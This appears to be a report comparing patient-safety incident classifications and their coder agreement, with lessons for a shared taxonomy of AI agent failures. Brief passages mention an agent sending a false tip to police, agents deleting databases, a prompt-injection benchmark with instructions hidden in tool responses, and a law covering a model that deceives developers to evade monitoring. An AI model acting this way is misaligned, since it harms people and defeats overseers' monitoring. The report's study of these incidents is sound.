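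*A review of medical error taxonomies* (Taib, McIntosh and colleagues, 2011) compared 26 schemes. About a third did not classify systemic factors, such as staffing or equipment design. By then, public pressure for better records had grown, after the report *To Err Is Human* drew attention to medical error in the United States. ASHRM, an American society of healthcare risk managers, complained that the lack of a universal taxonomy had complicated the debate on patient safety.

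Researchers kept creating new schemes anyway, and by 2023 they had published at least 77 classifications and ontologies (formal sets of concepts and relations) for patient safety. Of these, 13 covered all of medicine, 16 covered only medication, and eight covered only surgery.

### Four schemes and what they sort by

The index of the National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention (NCC MERP), an American body, sorts medication errors by harm. The table follows the definitions in *Medication Errors in Psychiatric Hospitals*.

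| Category | Outcome |
|---|---|
| A | Circumstances could have led to an error |
| B | An error occurred, but the medication did not reach the patient |
| C | It reached the patient and did no harm |
| D | It did no harm, but the patient needed extra monitoring |
| E | Temporary harm that needed treatment |
| F | Temporary harm that led to a hospital stay or prolonged one |
| G | Permanent harm |
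| H | The patient nearly died |
| I | The patient died |

A tenfold overdose belongs in category B if a pharmacist catches it, but may belong in category I if nobody does. The category therefore reflects the outcome, not the mistake itself. Some researchers instead use the index to rate potential harm. In *Incidence and Severity of Prescribing Errors in Parenteral Nutrition for Pediatric Inpatients*, three senior neonatologists rated each prescribing error as if it had reached the patient, which ruled out categories A and B. A "D" in that study doesn't measure the same thing as a "D" in a hospital's incident log, even though both use the same definition.

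The Eindhoven Classification Model sorts the root causes of events. *The nature and causes of unintended events reported at ten emergency departments* (Smits, Groenewegen and colleagues, 2009) applied it to 522 events in Dutch hospitals. The analyst writes the event at the top of a tree, puts its direct causes underneath, and keeps asking why each of those happened until the information runs out. The causes at the bottom are the root causes, and each gets one of 20 codes in five groups: technical, organisational, human, patient-related and unclassifiable. If a nurse gives a patient someone else's medicine, one root cause might be that the nurse didn't check the wristband (human, verification) and another that the ward's protocol was too complicated to follow (organisational, protocols).

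Three of the 20 codes are for "external" causes, which lie outside the control of the organisation doing the analysis. When a laboratory worker forgot to enter a test result, that was an external human cause for the emergency department, but the laboratory's own analyst would presumably have recorded a slip. The calendar tool that gave an agent an ambiguous date raised the same problem. The researcher classified 46% of root causes in the emergency departments as external, but she had interviewed only emergency staff.

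LINNEAUS, an international collaboration on primary care, built its classification for that setting. Incidents in general practice look quite different from those in hospitals. *Prevalence and consequences of patient safety incidents in general practice* (Gaal, Verstappen and colleagues, 2011) reports 211 incidents in the records of 1,000 Dutch patients. More than half were organisational, such as a referral letter that wasn't ready when promised, and 149 had no tangible effect on the patient. Separate categories for blood products and oxygen would do little to distinguish these incidents from one another.

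The World Health Organization's International Classification for Patient Safety, published in 2009, was meant to bring the other schemes together. It has ten high-level classes, including incident type, contributing factors, patient outcomes and detection, so a coder can record what happened, why, and with what harm separately. *A Comprehensive Overview of Medical Error in Hospitals Using Incident-Reporting Systems* (de Feijter, de Grave and colleagues, 2012) lists its 13 incident types, which include medication, documentation, staff behaviour, patient accidents, and resources and organisational management. Resources and organisational management sounds more like a cause than an event, so the classification doesn't fully separate what happened from why.

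While the WHO scheme was still in development, Braithwaite, Runciman and Merry wrote in *Towards safer, better healthcare* (2009) that it would rest on "natural categories", groups of problems that clinicians recognise and that share a solution. They expected coders to be more reliable when the categories were more intuitive. *The International Classification of Patient Safety* (2009) questions whether the scheme is a classification at all. It points out that the classes of a true classification must not overlap and must together cover every case, whereas a coder may assign one incident to several of the WHO types. It suggests that "information model" or "template" would be a better name.

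*Understanding the Limits of Patient Safety Classification Systems* (Jabin, 2026) uses an example to show how differently these schemes work. A doctor enters a medication order, the ordering software accepts it twice, and someone catches the duplicate before it causes harm. The labels below are illustrative, and another coder could choose others.

| Scheme | What the coder records | Possible label |
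|---|---|---|
| NCC MERP index | Harm | Category B |
| Eindhoven | Each root cause | Technical, design; perhaps also human, verification |
| LINNEAUS | Incidents in primary care | Outside its scope if this was a hospital |
| WHO | Incident type, with causes and outcome recorded separately | Medication; perhaps also medical device |

Jabin notes that the same event could be classified as a medication error, a user's mistake, a workflow issue or a software design problem, depending on the scheme. All four labels are defensible, but a hospital that recorded only "user's mistake" would probably respond with training, and the software would still accept duplicate orders.

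### How much the schemes overlapped

Incident types, the most common concept, appeared in 41 of the 77 schemes, contributing factors or hazards in 31, patient outcomes in 29, and degree of harm in 25. Only five covered how incidents were detected. Many pairs of schemes therefore can't be translated into each other, because one records something the other leaves out.

Where schemes record the same thing, they seem to overlap most on harm. *Classification of patient-safety incidents in primary care* examined 21 existing approaches to classifying harm. Sixteen had death at one end of the scale, 12 had no harm or an equivalent at the other, and 11 used three steps in between, such as mild, moderate and severe. Harm has a natural order, which probably makes it easier for separate groups to arrive at similar scales. Groups still adjust these scales. In a survey of children's hospitals, *Variability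 in Serious Safety Event Classification among Children's Hospitals*, 67 of 82 hospitals used the same five-level scheme for serious events, but another six used a four-level version.

Causes and mechanisms are much harder to match across taxonomies. In *Mapping Concepts in Medical Error Taxonomies*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2006) tried to merge eight taxonomies and found two problems. The taxonomies differed in granularity, and they placed the same term under different categories, which Zhu and colleagues call asymmetry. For instance, fatigue could be a property of the nurse in one scheme and a working condition in another. The merged scheme had 12 dimensions. Researchers who mapped agent taxonomies onto MAST also had both problems.

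Skrisovska and colleagues asked 124 participants and 13 tutors in simulated emergencies to rank how common various errors were, using both Reason's categories and a list of ten errors written for medical teaching. They then looked for correlations between the two sets of rankings and found six, three of them negative. That is fewer than chance alone should produce. The two schemes allow 50 pairs, and testing participants and tutors separately makes 100 tests, of which about ten would pass the threshold (p below 0.1) even if no pair were related. Even a real correlation wouldn't show that a category in one scheme matches one in the other, because two different errors can become common together.

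A taxonomy can also fail to fit the records that people keep. Brixey, Johnson and Zhang (2002), in *Evaluating a Medical Error Taxonomy*, tested the full NCC MERP taxonomy, which has codes for causes as well as the harm index. They applied it to 71 reports, received by the US Food and Drug Administration, of infusion pump incidents attributed to user error. They could code the type of error in 64 reports, usually a drug delivered too fast. They could code a human cause in only 36, and all 36 got the same code, "performance deficit".

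The code "performance deficit" records little more than that somebody did something wrong, so the pump's manufacturer can't learn from it which screen to redesign. In 61 reports, investigators had examined the pump, failed to confirm a malfunction and attributed the problem to the user. Brixey and colleagues object that a pump can work as designed and still be so confusing that people program it wrongly.

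### Agreement on events and on causes

*Analysis of unintended events in hospitals* (Smits, Janssen and colleagues, 2009) reports the best test of the Eindhoven model. Experienced analysts had already analysed 2,028 events from 30 hospital units, and the researchers had 300 of the reports analysed again. They used half of these to compare the causes that analysts wrote down, and the other half to compare the codes that analysts gave to causes.

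| What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|
| Code for a root cause, main group | Kappa 0.71 |
| Code for a root cause, subcategory | Kappa 0.63 |
| Number of root causes in an event | Kappa 0.46 |
| Descriptions of root causes | 54% agreed, 17% partly agreed, 29% did not agree |

The emergency department study gives nearly the same figures for the first and third of these, 0.70 and 0.45. Analysts agreed more on how to code causes than on how many there were. They can only agree on the code for a cause if they are both looking at the same cause, so the 0.71 presumably leaves out cases in which one analyst found a cause that the other missed. Two analysts who separately find and code the causes in the same report should agree less often than the 0.71 suggests. Most coding disagreements concerned external causes, which Smits and colleagues recommend merging into one category.

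Disagreement about the number of causes changes the percentages. The method has no rule for when to stop asking why. An analyst who stops early will tend to record human causes, since the nurse's mistake is near the top of the tree and the reasons for it are further down. The emergency department study, with one analyst, found 1.6 root causes per event. *Feasibility and reliability of PRISMA-Medical for specialty-based incident analysis* (Snijders, van der Schaaf and colleagues, 2009) found 2.4 when committees used the same model, mostly in neonatal intensive care. The difference may be because incidents in intensive care have more causes or because committees ask why more often.

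Snijders and colleagues also found that agreement fell as the categories got finer. The committees reached a kappa of 0.70 to 0.81 when they distinguished between technical, organisational and human causes. Kappa was 0.53 to 0.59 for Rasmussen's three kinds of human error, and 0.40 to 0.47 for the kinds of rule-based error. The committees agreed least on the finest distinctions, which would be the most useful for choosing a remedy.

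Agreement on the WHO scheme depends heavily on how researchers run the test. In the Dutch hospital study by de Feijter and colleagues, one researcher coded 300 reports and discussed them with a second until they agreed. The first then coded the rest, and the second independently coded a random 10% sample. Their kappa was 0.73, but it covers only the first type recorded for each report, and about a fifth of all labels were second or third types.

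*Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?* (Bowditch, Molloy and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest agreement. Two researchers classified 20 Australian investigations together and then 40 separately. Kappa was 0.95 for the main incident type and 0.82 for a finer level that recorded what went wrong. The joint practice must have helped, and so must the investigation reports, which averaged more than 21 pages and were written by people who had already established what happened. For contributing factors, one researcher coded each report and the team settled doubtful cases at weekly meetings, so the study has no agreement figure for why the incidents happened.

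Without practice, agreement on the WHO types can be much lower. In *Validating the Danish adaptation of the World Health Organization's International Classification*, Mikkelsen, Thommesen and Andersen (2013) sent 58 incident reports to 43 hospital safety managers with a short guide and no training, and 33 managers replied. They could assign any number of the 29 types to each report, and average agreement per report was 0.51. On average, each manager assigned 2.5 types to a report, but the managers together assigned almost nine different types. They assigned 11 types to one report that described little more than a failure to order a necessary chest X-ray, and the researchers thought four of those types were justified.

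| Danish incident type | Kappa | Reports to which at least one manager assigned it |
|---|---|---|
| Fall | 0.94 | 7% |
| Medication | 0.83 | 26% |
| Patient identification | 0.77 | 14% |
| Treatment or monitoring | 0.38 | 79% |
| Resources and organisation | 0.31 | 97% |
| Diagnosis or assessment | 0.28 | 60% |
| Communication and documentation | 0.27 | 90% |

Mikkelsen and colleagues found lower agreement on types that were used more widely. This is partly a result of their measure, because with 33 people coding, at least one will apply a vague category to almost every report, so disagreement itself makes a type look common. The differences between types are still informative. Falls were rare in the sample, which can lower kappa, yet the managers almost always recognised one. By contrast, a coder who thinks for long enough can attribute almost any incident to resources or poor communication.

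These results suggest that coders agree more on what happened than on why it happened, but the study of general practice is a counter-example. Gaal and colleagues report a kappa of 0.64 for the type of incident and 0.74 for its cause under the Eindhoven model. However, the 0.74 covers only the first cause each reviewer gave, although the 211 incidents had 348 causes in total. The test sample was also just 50 patient records, which would contain about ten incidents at the rate found in the whole study. With so few incidents, a single changed label could account for the difference between the kappas.

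Agreement was also lower in the Danish study than for Eindhoven causes, even though the Danish managers were coding what happened. They had no training and could choose several types, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether events are coded more reliably than causes. Taken together, the studies suggest that coders agree well on concrete events such as falls, and reasonably well on the broad group an already identified cause belongs to. They agree much less on which causes an incident had and how many.

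Specialised schemes may improve reliability. Taib, McIntosh and Caponecchia (2012) found that coders classified medication errors more reliably with the specialised NCC MERP taxonomy than with a generic one. Skrisovska and colleagues suggest that specialised schemes do better because they use the same words as the people who write the reports. But that vocabulary makes it harder to share results with other specialties.

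### Short reports and full traces

The Danish reports averaged 113 words, while the traces behind MAST averaged more than 15,000 lines. Mikkelsen and colleagues found that an extra 80 words in a report raised agreement by about ten percentage points, but agreement can't keep rising with length indefinitely. A longer incident report includes details that a shorter one leaves out, whereas most of a long trace is routine, and readers overlook errors in it.

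Medical coders also usually start from an account by someone who has already decided that something went wrong. Gaal and colleagues' reviewers instead searched whole patient records for incidents, which is closer to reading agent traces. They agreed less on whether a record contained an incident (kappa 0.58) than on any of the labels they then gave the incident. People who search agent traces for errors without a suggested label have similar trouble agreeing.

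Relying on reports also limits which medical errors researchers can count. De Feijter and colleagues found that problems with diagnosis made up 0.8% of the labels from staff incident reports, 9.7% of those from patients' complaints and 16% of those from reviews of patients who had died. Staff may not know a diagnosis was wrong, or may see no point in reporting it. Agent developers can record every run, whether or not anyone notices a problem, so their counts should be better if somebody reads the traces. Anthropic had a record of the false tip to the Philadelphia police for more than two months before finding it.

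Some of the medical categories don't apply to agents. Eight of the 20 Eindhoven codes are based on Rasmussen's account of how people act, including one for tripping. There is no good reason to assume that practice or rest would help a language model that sends a malformed request, even though the error may resemble a human slip.

Researchers have a better way to settle disputes about agent failures than about medical errors, because an agent's developers can restore a run to the disputed step, change one thing and let it continue, several times if necessary. The analyst in the emergency department study could ask staff what had happened, but she couldn't repeat the same case with a wristband check to see whether it would have prevented the mistake. Medicine's low agreement on causes is therefore less discouraging for research on agents than it looks, at least where a run can be restored and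 its outcome checked.

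## What a shared classification did for patient safety

The WHO agrees with critics who doubt that its International Classification for Patient Safety is really a classification. *The conceptual framework for the international classification for patient safety* (WHO, 2009) states that the framework "is not a classification". *Patient Safety Incident Reporting and Learning Systems* (WHO, 2020) says that a long consultation produced formal definitions and a conceptual framework, but no complete classification.

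### Who adopted it and who changed it

WHO gives three reasons for the scheme's limited use. Many reporting systems already existed, the framework served wider purposes than incident reporting, and few people knew about it. The existing systems were probably the biggest obstacle, because a hospital that changes its categories can no longer easily compare new incidents with its own old ones. Reporting systems are also still far from universal. *Analysis of incident reports in information systems for patient safety management* cites WHO's first interim report on patient safety, in which only 32% of countries had reporting systems in at least 60% of their health institutions.

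The framework has had more influence as a source of definitions and headings. Denmark adapted the framework's incident types, and *Risk Management and Patient Safety in the Artificial Intelligence Era* used them to group the findings of 36 studies. ICD-11, the latest revision of the WHO's International Classification of Diseases, also draws on the framework and has codes for safety incidents and near misses. ICD-11 may spread the framework's concepts further than the 2009 document did, since hospitals already use ICD codes for other purposes.

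Some teams kept the framework's concepts and wrote their own detailed categories. *Analysis of applying a patient safety taxonomy* (Purchase, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) describes one of the more successful schemes, the Patient Safety (PISA) classification. A group at Cardiff University built it from 13,600 incident reports because no available classification was detailed enough for primary care. PISA has separate codes for what happened, why it happened, the outcome for the patient and the severity of the harm. Coders have applied it to more than 75,000 reports, and researchers in six countries use it.

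The COVID-19 pandemic tested whether the scheme could cope with new kinds of incident. Purchase and colleagues coded reports from British patients and French GPs during the first wave, drafted possible new codes such as "patient fearful of attending healthcare service", and discussed them with six experts. The experts decided that the scheme needed no new codes, although two of them had helped develop it, which may have biased them. Of 48 delayed diagnoses reported by GPs, 24 had "patient behaviour" as a contributing factor. Many of these patients had stayed away because they were afraid of catching the virus, but the code doesn't record that reason. The experts argued that a code only has to identify reports that deserve a closer look, which is reasonable if someone then reads those reports. Researchers who studied prison health care did add codes, such as "lockdown rules" for times when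 prisoners can't leave their cells.

The Cardiff researchers also found the WHO's harm scale too coarse. In *Classification of patient-safety incidents in primary care*, Cooper and colleagues point out that it covers only physical harm and doesn't separate near misses from other harmless incidents. If a receptionist issues a prescription for twice the right dose and the pharmacist corrects it, the incident gets the same grade as an uncorrected mistake that happened to do no harm. Among earlier scales designed for primary care, four treated hospital admission as severe harm and two as moderate. The researchers' new scale counts a few hours in an emergency department as moderate and a long stay in a high-dependency unit as severe. It also adds psychological harm and a category for reports with too little detail. These changes are sensible, but the field already had 21 ways of grading harm,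 and the new scale added another.

New technology also led to new schemes. The WHO's "medical device" type didn't take health software into account, so researchers created a separate Health Information Technology Classification System (HIT-CS), according to *Assessing the healthcare quality issues for digital incident reporting in Sweden*. *Classification of Electronic Health Record–Related Patient Safety Incidents* (Palojoki, Saranto and colleagues, 2021) then found that categories based on older software didn't fit newer software well. The Finnish team studied a university hospital that introduced a new record system in 2018. Reports of incidents involving electronic records rose from 82 in the six months before the change to 501 in the six months after.

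The Finnish researchers began with eight categories from an earlier tool and ended with 13 main classes. They added subcategories for data that went wrong between the old and new systems, and separated problems with clinical workflow from problems with usability. Unplanned downtime, which earlier studies had found, didn't occur. The team couldn't identify a specific cause for 89 of the 427 classified incidents, so it put them in a class for the "medication section" of the software. That class records where in the software the problem arose, which gives the supplier little idea of what to repair. Another 74 reports stayed unclassified because they had too little information or might not have involved the record system.

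### What reporting achieved

Cooper and colleagues write that England and Wales produce about 100,000 incident reports a month, but that there is little evidence such reporting systems have made incidents rarer or less severe overall. WHO reached a similar conclusion. At its 2016 meeting with representatives of 18 countries, examples of safety improvements that came from analysing reports were "very scarce".

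This disappointing result isn't a direct test of classification, because neither source compares hospitals that share categories with hospitals that don't. Reports are also a poor measure of harm, because reporting systems pick up only about 7–15% of adverse events. If staff become more willing to report, the number of recorded incidents rises even if care gets safer. Hospitals also often respond to an incident with more training or a new guideline, which WHO considers too weak to reduce the risk reliably, and better categories can't make up for a poor response. However, WHO also lists taxonomies among the obstacles, because many don't group reports in ways that reveal weaknesses in the system.

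The benefit of pooling reports seems to depend on the kind of hazard. WHO finds that totals from very large numbers of reports show broad patterns but little that anyone can act on immediately. Large databases are more useful for noticing clusters of rare events that no single hospital would recognise. England's health service divides its work similarly. NHS England's *How we acted on patient safety issues you recorded* lists specific hazards found through reports, such as syringe caps that newborn babies could choke on and blood glucose test strips that staff confused with ketone strips. Falls and diagnostic errors, by contrast, "have complex causes and no simple solutions". Hospitals already know about these problems, so more reports of them add little.

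### Penicillin and penicillamine

Penicillins are antibiotics that can cause a fatal reaction in people who are allergic to them. Doctors prescribe penicillamine, which is not an antibiotic, for Wilson's disease and severe rheumatoid arthritis. NHS England's *National patient safety alert* (2025) warned that staff were recording penicillin allergies as penicillamine allergies. A doctor who relied on such a record could give a penicillin to an allergic patient.

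The design of prescribing software made the mistake easy. In some systems, the allergy search covers only the names of individual drugs, but "penicillin" is the name of a group. A clinician who types "penicill" therefore sees only penicillamine. Other systems list groups and drugs together in alphabetical order, which puts penicillamine first. Hospitals and GP practices can also pass on the wrong entry when they share records.

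NHS England searched its two national databases for incidents from 2021 to 2023 that mentioned penicillin or penicillamine in connection with an allergy. Clinicians reviewed the results and identified 315 relevant reports, about one in 24,000 of the roughly 7.7 million incidents recorded in England over those years. In one, a nursing home resident died after taking a penicillin-based antibiotic, and their GP record listed the allergy as penicillamine. Staff had graded the other 314 as low or no harm. A single hospital might have seen one or two such incidents in three years and blamed them on carelessness, but the combined reports pointed to the way software displays drug names as a cause.

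The alert told health organisations to find every patient with a recorded penicillamine allergy, have a clinician check each entry, correct the records and work with software suppliers on warnings. In Leicestershire and Rutland, *NPSA Harm Alert* (Mistry, 2026) gave GP practices one search to find existing entries and another to run every month for new ones. The national deadline was 20 November 2026, so it is too early to know how well the corrections have worked. The monthly searches should at least show whether staff are still making the mistake.

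The case is good evidence for pooling reports, but weaker evidence for classifying them. NHS England found the 315 reports with a keyword search, and its clinicians then read them. Coders could reasonably have filed the incidents under medication, documentation or medical devices, so no single category would have contained them all. The harm grade may have helped, because NHS England uses it to decide which reports its clinicians review first, and the death may have drawn attention to the problem. But a reviewer who read only the serious incidents would have found one of the 315 reports.

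### A larger system and a smaller one

Most of the 315 reports came from the National Reporting and Learning System (NRLS), England's first national database of incidents. It held more than 20 million reports, but its 20-year-old technology prevented significant changes to its categories, as the head of the project to replace it explains in MEG Support Tools' *Lucie Mussett*. The replacement, Learn from Patient Safety Events (LFPSE), started in July 2021, and NHS England closed the old system in June 2024. LFPSE now records more than 2.5 million events a year, according to NHS England's *Learn from patient safety events (LFPSE) service*.

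The new system refines full classification. NHS England's *NRLS to LFPSE Transition Report (January 2021 to December 2024)* explains that one incident can now involve several patients, each with a separate grade of harm. Staff grade psychological harm separately from physical harm, and can record risks and examples of good care as well as incidents. The system also distinguishes the organisation that reports an incident from the one where it happened, and NHS England can revise the categories more easily. *LFPSE Hub*, a page from the software supplier RLDatix, announced a sixth version for summer 2025.

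Comparisons with earlier years became less reliable, even though the five grades of physical harm stayed the same apart from clearer definitions. The table compares monthly averages for the periods when each system held most of the reports.

| Physical harm | NRLS, January 2021 to September 2023 | LFPSE, July to December 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 144,163 | 149,026 | +3.4% |
| Low | 52,780 | 68,544 | +29.9% |
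| Moderate | 6,160 | 11,660 | +89.3% |
| Severe | 642 | 1,199 | +86.9% |
| Fatal | 558 | 1,273 | +128.0% |

NHS England considers a real increase in harm unlikely. Under the old system, hospitals uploaded reports in batches and had time to check the grades first, but the new one receives reports immediately. Many users were also new to the system, and different kinds of organisation had begun reporting. Recorded fatal incidents rose the most, which is surprising because death should be the easiest outcome to classify.

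After 2009, the WHO instead looked for the minimum information that every reporting system should record. Its *Minimal Information Model User Guide* presents the result as a simple tool for countries that are only starting to collect reports or that struggle to get anything practical from large amounts of data. The basic version has eight categories of information and the advanced version has ten, including the time, place, type and outcome of the incident. Both also have space for a description in the reporter's own words.

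This retreat from full classification was probably wise. When the WHO compared reports from Belgium, Canada, Denmark and Japan, the details varied greatly but the broad categories were more consistent. In a second evaluation in 2015, it reviewed 407 reports in 25 formats from ten European countries and found that seven of them already recorded everything in the model. But this only means that their forms had fields for the same kinds of information. Staff in two countries could both fill in a field for causes and still disagree about what caused the same incident, and the WHO acknowledges that the categories for causes need more work. The European evaluation also found that the reporting systems were of very limited use for learning.

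The free text may be the most valuable part of the model, since it allows searches like the one for penicillamine. WHO also reproduces a comparison by the safety researcher Carl Macrae, in which other industries use taxonomies for basic analysis and for finding old reports, while health care tends to expect them to "accurately explain and map complex realities".

### One monitoring failure under five frameworks

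In *Health Information Technology–Related Loss of Central Surveillance Data*, Jabin (2026) classified one incident in five ways. On 18 January 2026, the central monitoring system in a heart intensive care unit lost its connection to the server at about 11 am and again at about 1 pm. It neither displayed nor stored patients' data during either outage, and no alert sounded. Staff noticed only at 4 pm, when they tried to view the recordings. A trained user followed the restart instructions, but the system froze, and the IT department had to restart the main computer. The investigation found no confirmed harm to any patient.

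Three of the five frameworks are new here. SEIPS 2.0 describes how people, tasks, tools and organisations interact. Sittig and Singh's sociotechnical model covers health software together with its users and setting. HFACS-Healthcare covers human errors and the conditions behind them. The last column of the table is based on Jabin's published coding.

| Framework | Main label | What it captured | What it missed |
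|---|---|---|---|
| WHO framework | Documentation or information incident | Late detection; no confirmed harm, but potential for severe harm | Whether the failure affected one patient or many |
| HIT-CS | Failure of system availability | Failed restart, permanent loss of data, several patients affected | Why the unit had no alert or backup |
| SEIPS 2.0 | Disruption of the work system | Which tasks staff couldn't do; dependence on the IT department | Whether the failure affected one patient or many |
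| Sociotechnical model | Infrastructure failure | No alerts, no backup, an unresponsive screen | Which of its ten dimensions mattered most, since all ten had an entry |
| HFACS-Healthcare | Organisational influences and working conditions | No unsafe acts by staff; weak oversight of the system | The outcome for patients |

Jabin emphasises that all five frameworks pointed to a failure of the system rather than the staff. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Jabin applied all five to the same short report, which already described a technical fault and staff who followed their instructions. Five coders using one framework each might have disagreed more. Jabin also helped develop HIT-CS.

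The differences are more informative. HIT-CS placed the late detection under human use of information, HFACS placed it under inadequate supervision, and the sociotechnical model attributed it to the absence of alerts. A count of human factors in HIT-CS records would include this incident, even though the staff received no warning. None of the five sets of codes preserved the times, so "delayed detection" could mean five minutes or the five hours that passed between the first lost connection and its discovery.

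### Do the limits come from classification itself?

In August 2026, Jabin argued that incidents involving health software will always lose something when people classify them. The main example is again the duplicate medication order, and Jabin identifies four losses:

- The software, the workflow and the doctor's action caused the duplicate together, but a coder has to record them as separate factors.
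- The record captures the moment when somebody found the duplicate and leaves out the events that led to it.
- If the same software produces duplicates on several wards, the database will contain several apparently unrelated incidents.
- Categories based on what people visibly did make "use error" look like a natural explanation, even if the design of the software invited the error.

Jabin attributes these losses to classification itself, because any scheme has to simplify cases, draw boundaries and keep its categories stable. On this view, adding categories only moves the losses elsewhere, and a language model that codes reports automatically will repeat them on a larger scale. Jabin still considers classification "indispensable" for monitoring safety, learning from incidents and governing health care, and recommends using it alongside narratives and detailed investigations.

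The main evidence for the general claim is that the same problems recur across existing schemes, but this could be because their designers borrowed from one another and worked with similar report forms. Some schemes already avoid part of the loss, which suggests that the four limits don't all have the same cause.

Classifications lose the sequence of events mostly because of how they are designed. PISA coders can record the events that led to an incident in chronological order. In the intensive-care case, two extra fields, for when the failure began and when staff noticed it, would have preserved the five-hour gap. Jabin accepts that such features help but maintains that they don't remove the limit. Some information, such as a decision about software settings made years earlier, would still be missing because the person who wrote the report didn't know about it, and a plain narrative by the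 same person would leave it out too.

Schemes can also record how far a problem has spread. HIT-CS recorded that the monitoring failure affected several patients, and England's new system allows several patients per incident. A field for the software version could link reports of duplicate orders from different wards. It would have helped less with the penicillamine mistake, because that occurred in more than one prescribing system. Someone had to notice what the reports had in common before any field could record it.

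Whether "use error" seems a natural explanation for an incident depends on which categories a scheme offers. The code "performance deficit", which coders used for infusion pump incidents, can't show that a confusing design contributed. HFACS at least allowed Jabin to record that staff had committed no unsafe acts. A scheme could go further and require coders who record a user's mistake to say whether the design had made it likely. This wouldn't help if nobody had examined the design, but the fault would then lie with the investigation rather than the scheme.

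Jabin's argument is strongest for interactions. Purchase and colleagues could count how often delayed diagnosis and patient behaviour occurred together, but they couldn't tell from the count how one had led to the other. A more specific code, such as "patient delayed seeking care for fear of infection", could describe the interaction. But if every interaction had its own code, few incidents would share one, and there would be little to count. Every classification faces this trade-off, because a category is useful for counting only if it ignores some differences between cases.

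Refining a classification also has drawbacks. Coders need time to fill in extra fields, and the Dutch committees that used the Eindhoven model agreed less often as its categories became finer. Keeping the original reports with their codes is an easier safeguard, and NHS England could find the penicillamine reports only because it had kept the originals.

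## Whether a shared ontology would help or fix categories too early

Researchers who study agent failures haven't adopted a framework as official as the WHO's, so they can still choose how much to standardise. The most ambitious option would be a shared ontology, a single set of concepts, definitions and relations that every study would use to record failures. It would settle, for example, what counts as a tool error, whether a tool error can cause a missed check, and how to label a run that contains both.

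### The case for agreeing now

If every team counted failures the same way, researchers could tell whether newer agents check their work better than older ones. They could also notice a serious failure that thirty teams had each seen only once. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the public mostly hears about dramatic cases, such as deleted databases, and that nobody collects the subtler failures that companies discover internally. A common format would make disclosed failures easier to combine, but it wouldn't make companies disclose them.

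Shared terms also let researchers compare tests with real failures. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 public records of agent incidents and demonstrated weaknesses. It then describes InjecAgent, a benchmark with 1,054 test cases, in the same terms. In every test case, an attacker hides instructions in a tool's response. Yet 92 of the registry's records are failures without any attacker, and 87 of those did real harm. A developer who tested an agent only with InjecAgent would miss all of these failures. The comparison required agreement on only a few fields, such as what kind of system failed and whether an attacker triggered the failure.

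New reporting laws make agreement more urgent. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares several of them. Under the EU's AI Act, a "serious incident" is one that has led to harm, such as a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. California's SB 53 also covers some cases without harm. For example, developers must report a frontier model that deceives them to get around their monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The same event could therefore be reportable in California but fall outside the EU definition, so adding the two sets of reports together would combine different kinds of events. Sidhu and colleagues argue that governments must eventually reconcile these definitions, because companies' legal duties depend on them.

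Waiting can also make alignment harder. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, written for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) argue that countries should align their reporting now because doing so retroactively would be "costly and inefficient". The WHO's experience with hospitals, which already had their own reporting systems, supports their argument.

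None of these proposals goes as far as a full ontology. Perset and colleagues started with 88 possible criteria from four existing systems and kept 29, of which only seven are mandatory, to create a common form that countries can adapt. Sidhu and colleagues write that analysis across many incidents requires a common taxonomy, but they accept that several taxonomies can coexist because they answer different questions. The people who argue most explicitly for standards in AI mostly ask for common definitions and reports, which are more modest than a full ontology and easier to defend.

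### How categories become hard to change

Agents may change too quickly for any set of categories to last. Microsoft added seven failure modes to its taxonomy after only a year. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a taxonomy of AI methods written before transformers, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other".

Some evidence suggests that categories can remain useful as agents change. Wang and colleagues found all 12 of their failure modes at both low and high autonomy, and conclude that their taxonomy won't need replacing as agents act more independently. But their modes describe a person's situation, such as being unable to stop the agent, which can arise with almost any machine. Categories for mechanisms, such as Microsoft's for attacks on agents that read screens, depend much more on how current agents work. The speed of change is therefore a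 better argument against standardising categories for mechanisms than against standardising categories for consequences.

A category can be expensive to remove even after it has stopped being useful. In *Sorting Things Out*, Bowker and Star (1999) describe how classifications become infrastructure as people build them into forms, software, laws and habits, and then stop noticing them. The original International Classification of Diseases had about 200 diseases because that was how many fit on the large census sheets of the time. When the US government decided in 1997 to let people choose more than one race on its forms, Bowker and Star estimated that the change would cost at least several million dollars.

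Something similar could happen with agents. Microsoft calls its taxonomy a "living document" and says it is not "a compliance checklist", but in the same announcement it tells red teamers to treat all seven new categories as mandatory areas to test. This is sensible security advice, but once a company has written its tests, dashboards and supplier contracts around seven categories, merging two overlapping ones means changing all of those too.

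Bowker and Star also warn of what they call convergence, in which people arrange their work around a classification until it seems true. Doctors who record only physical symptoms and offer only physical treatments will find it very hard to conclude that schizophrenia is anything other than a chemical imbalance. Suppose a shared ontology for agents had thirty categories for the model's mistakes and one for everything else. Developers would design their logs to distinguish the thirty, so later researchers would find plenty of evidence about models and very little about tools or permissions. They might then conclude that models cause nearly all failures, although Li and colleagues attributed almost half of the GitHub failures they studied to conditions outside the agent.

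### The warning from psychiatry

The American Psychiatric Association's Diagnostic and Statistical Manual (DSM) shows what can happen when people apply categories consistently without knowing what those categories represent. Since its third edition, clinicians have diagnosed mental disorders by checking a patient's symptoms against a list. *Rethinking psychiatric symptoms* describes a widespread view that these lists made clinicians agree more often on a diagnosis, but that patients with the same diagnosis may not have the same condition.

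*Evaluating the validity of animal models of mental disorder* gives an example from a 1990 paper by the psychiatrist Allen Frances and colleagues. A patient could meet the criteria for borderline personality disorder in 93 ways, and two patients could both qualify for schizotypal personality disorder without sharing any criteria. Two clinicians could agree on both patients every time, and their kappa, a measure of agreement, would not show how much patients with the same diagnosis differed.

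Steven Hyman, a former director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, argued in 2010 that people come to treat psychiatric diagnoses as real things because they have names. *ADHD and reification* compares this to the mistake of thinking that a name explains what it describes. A parent might say that a child can't concentrate because of ADHD, when the main evidence for ADHD is that the child can't concentrate. Someone could just as easily make this mistake with AI agents by saying that a team of them wasted an hour because of "step repetition", when that label only describes what they did.

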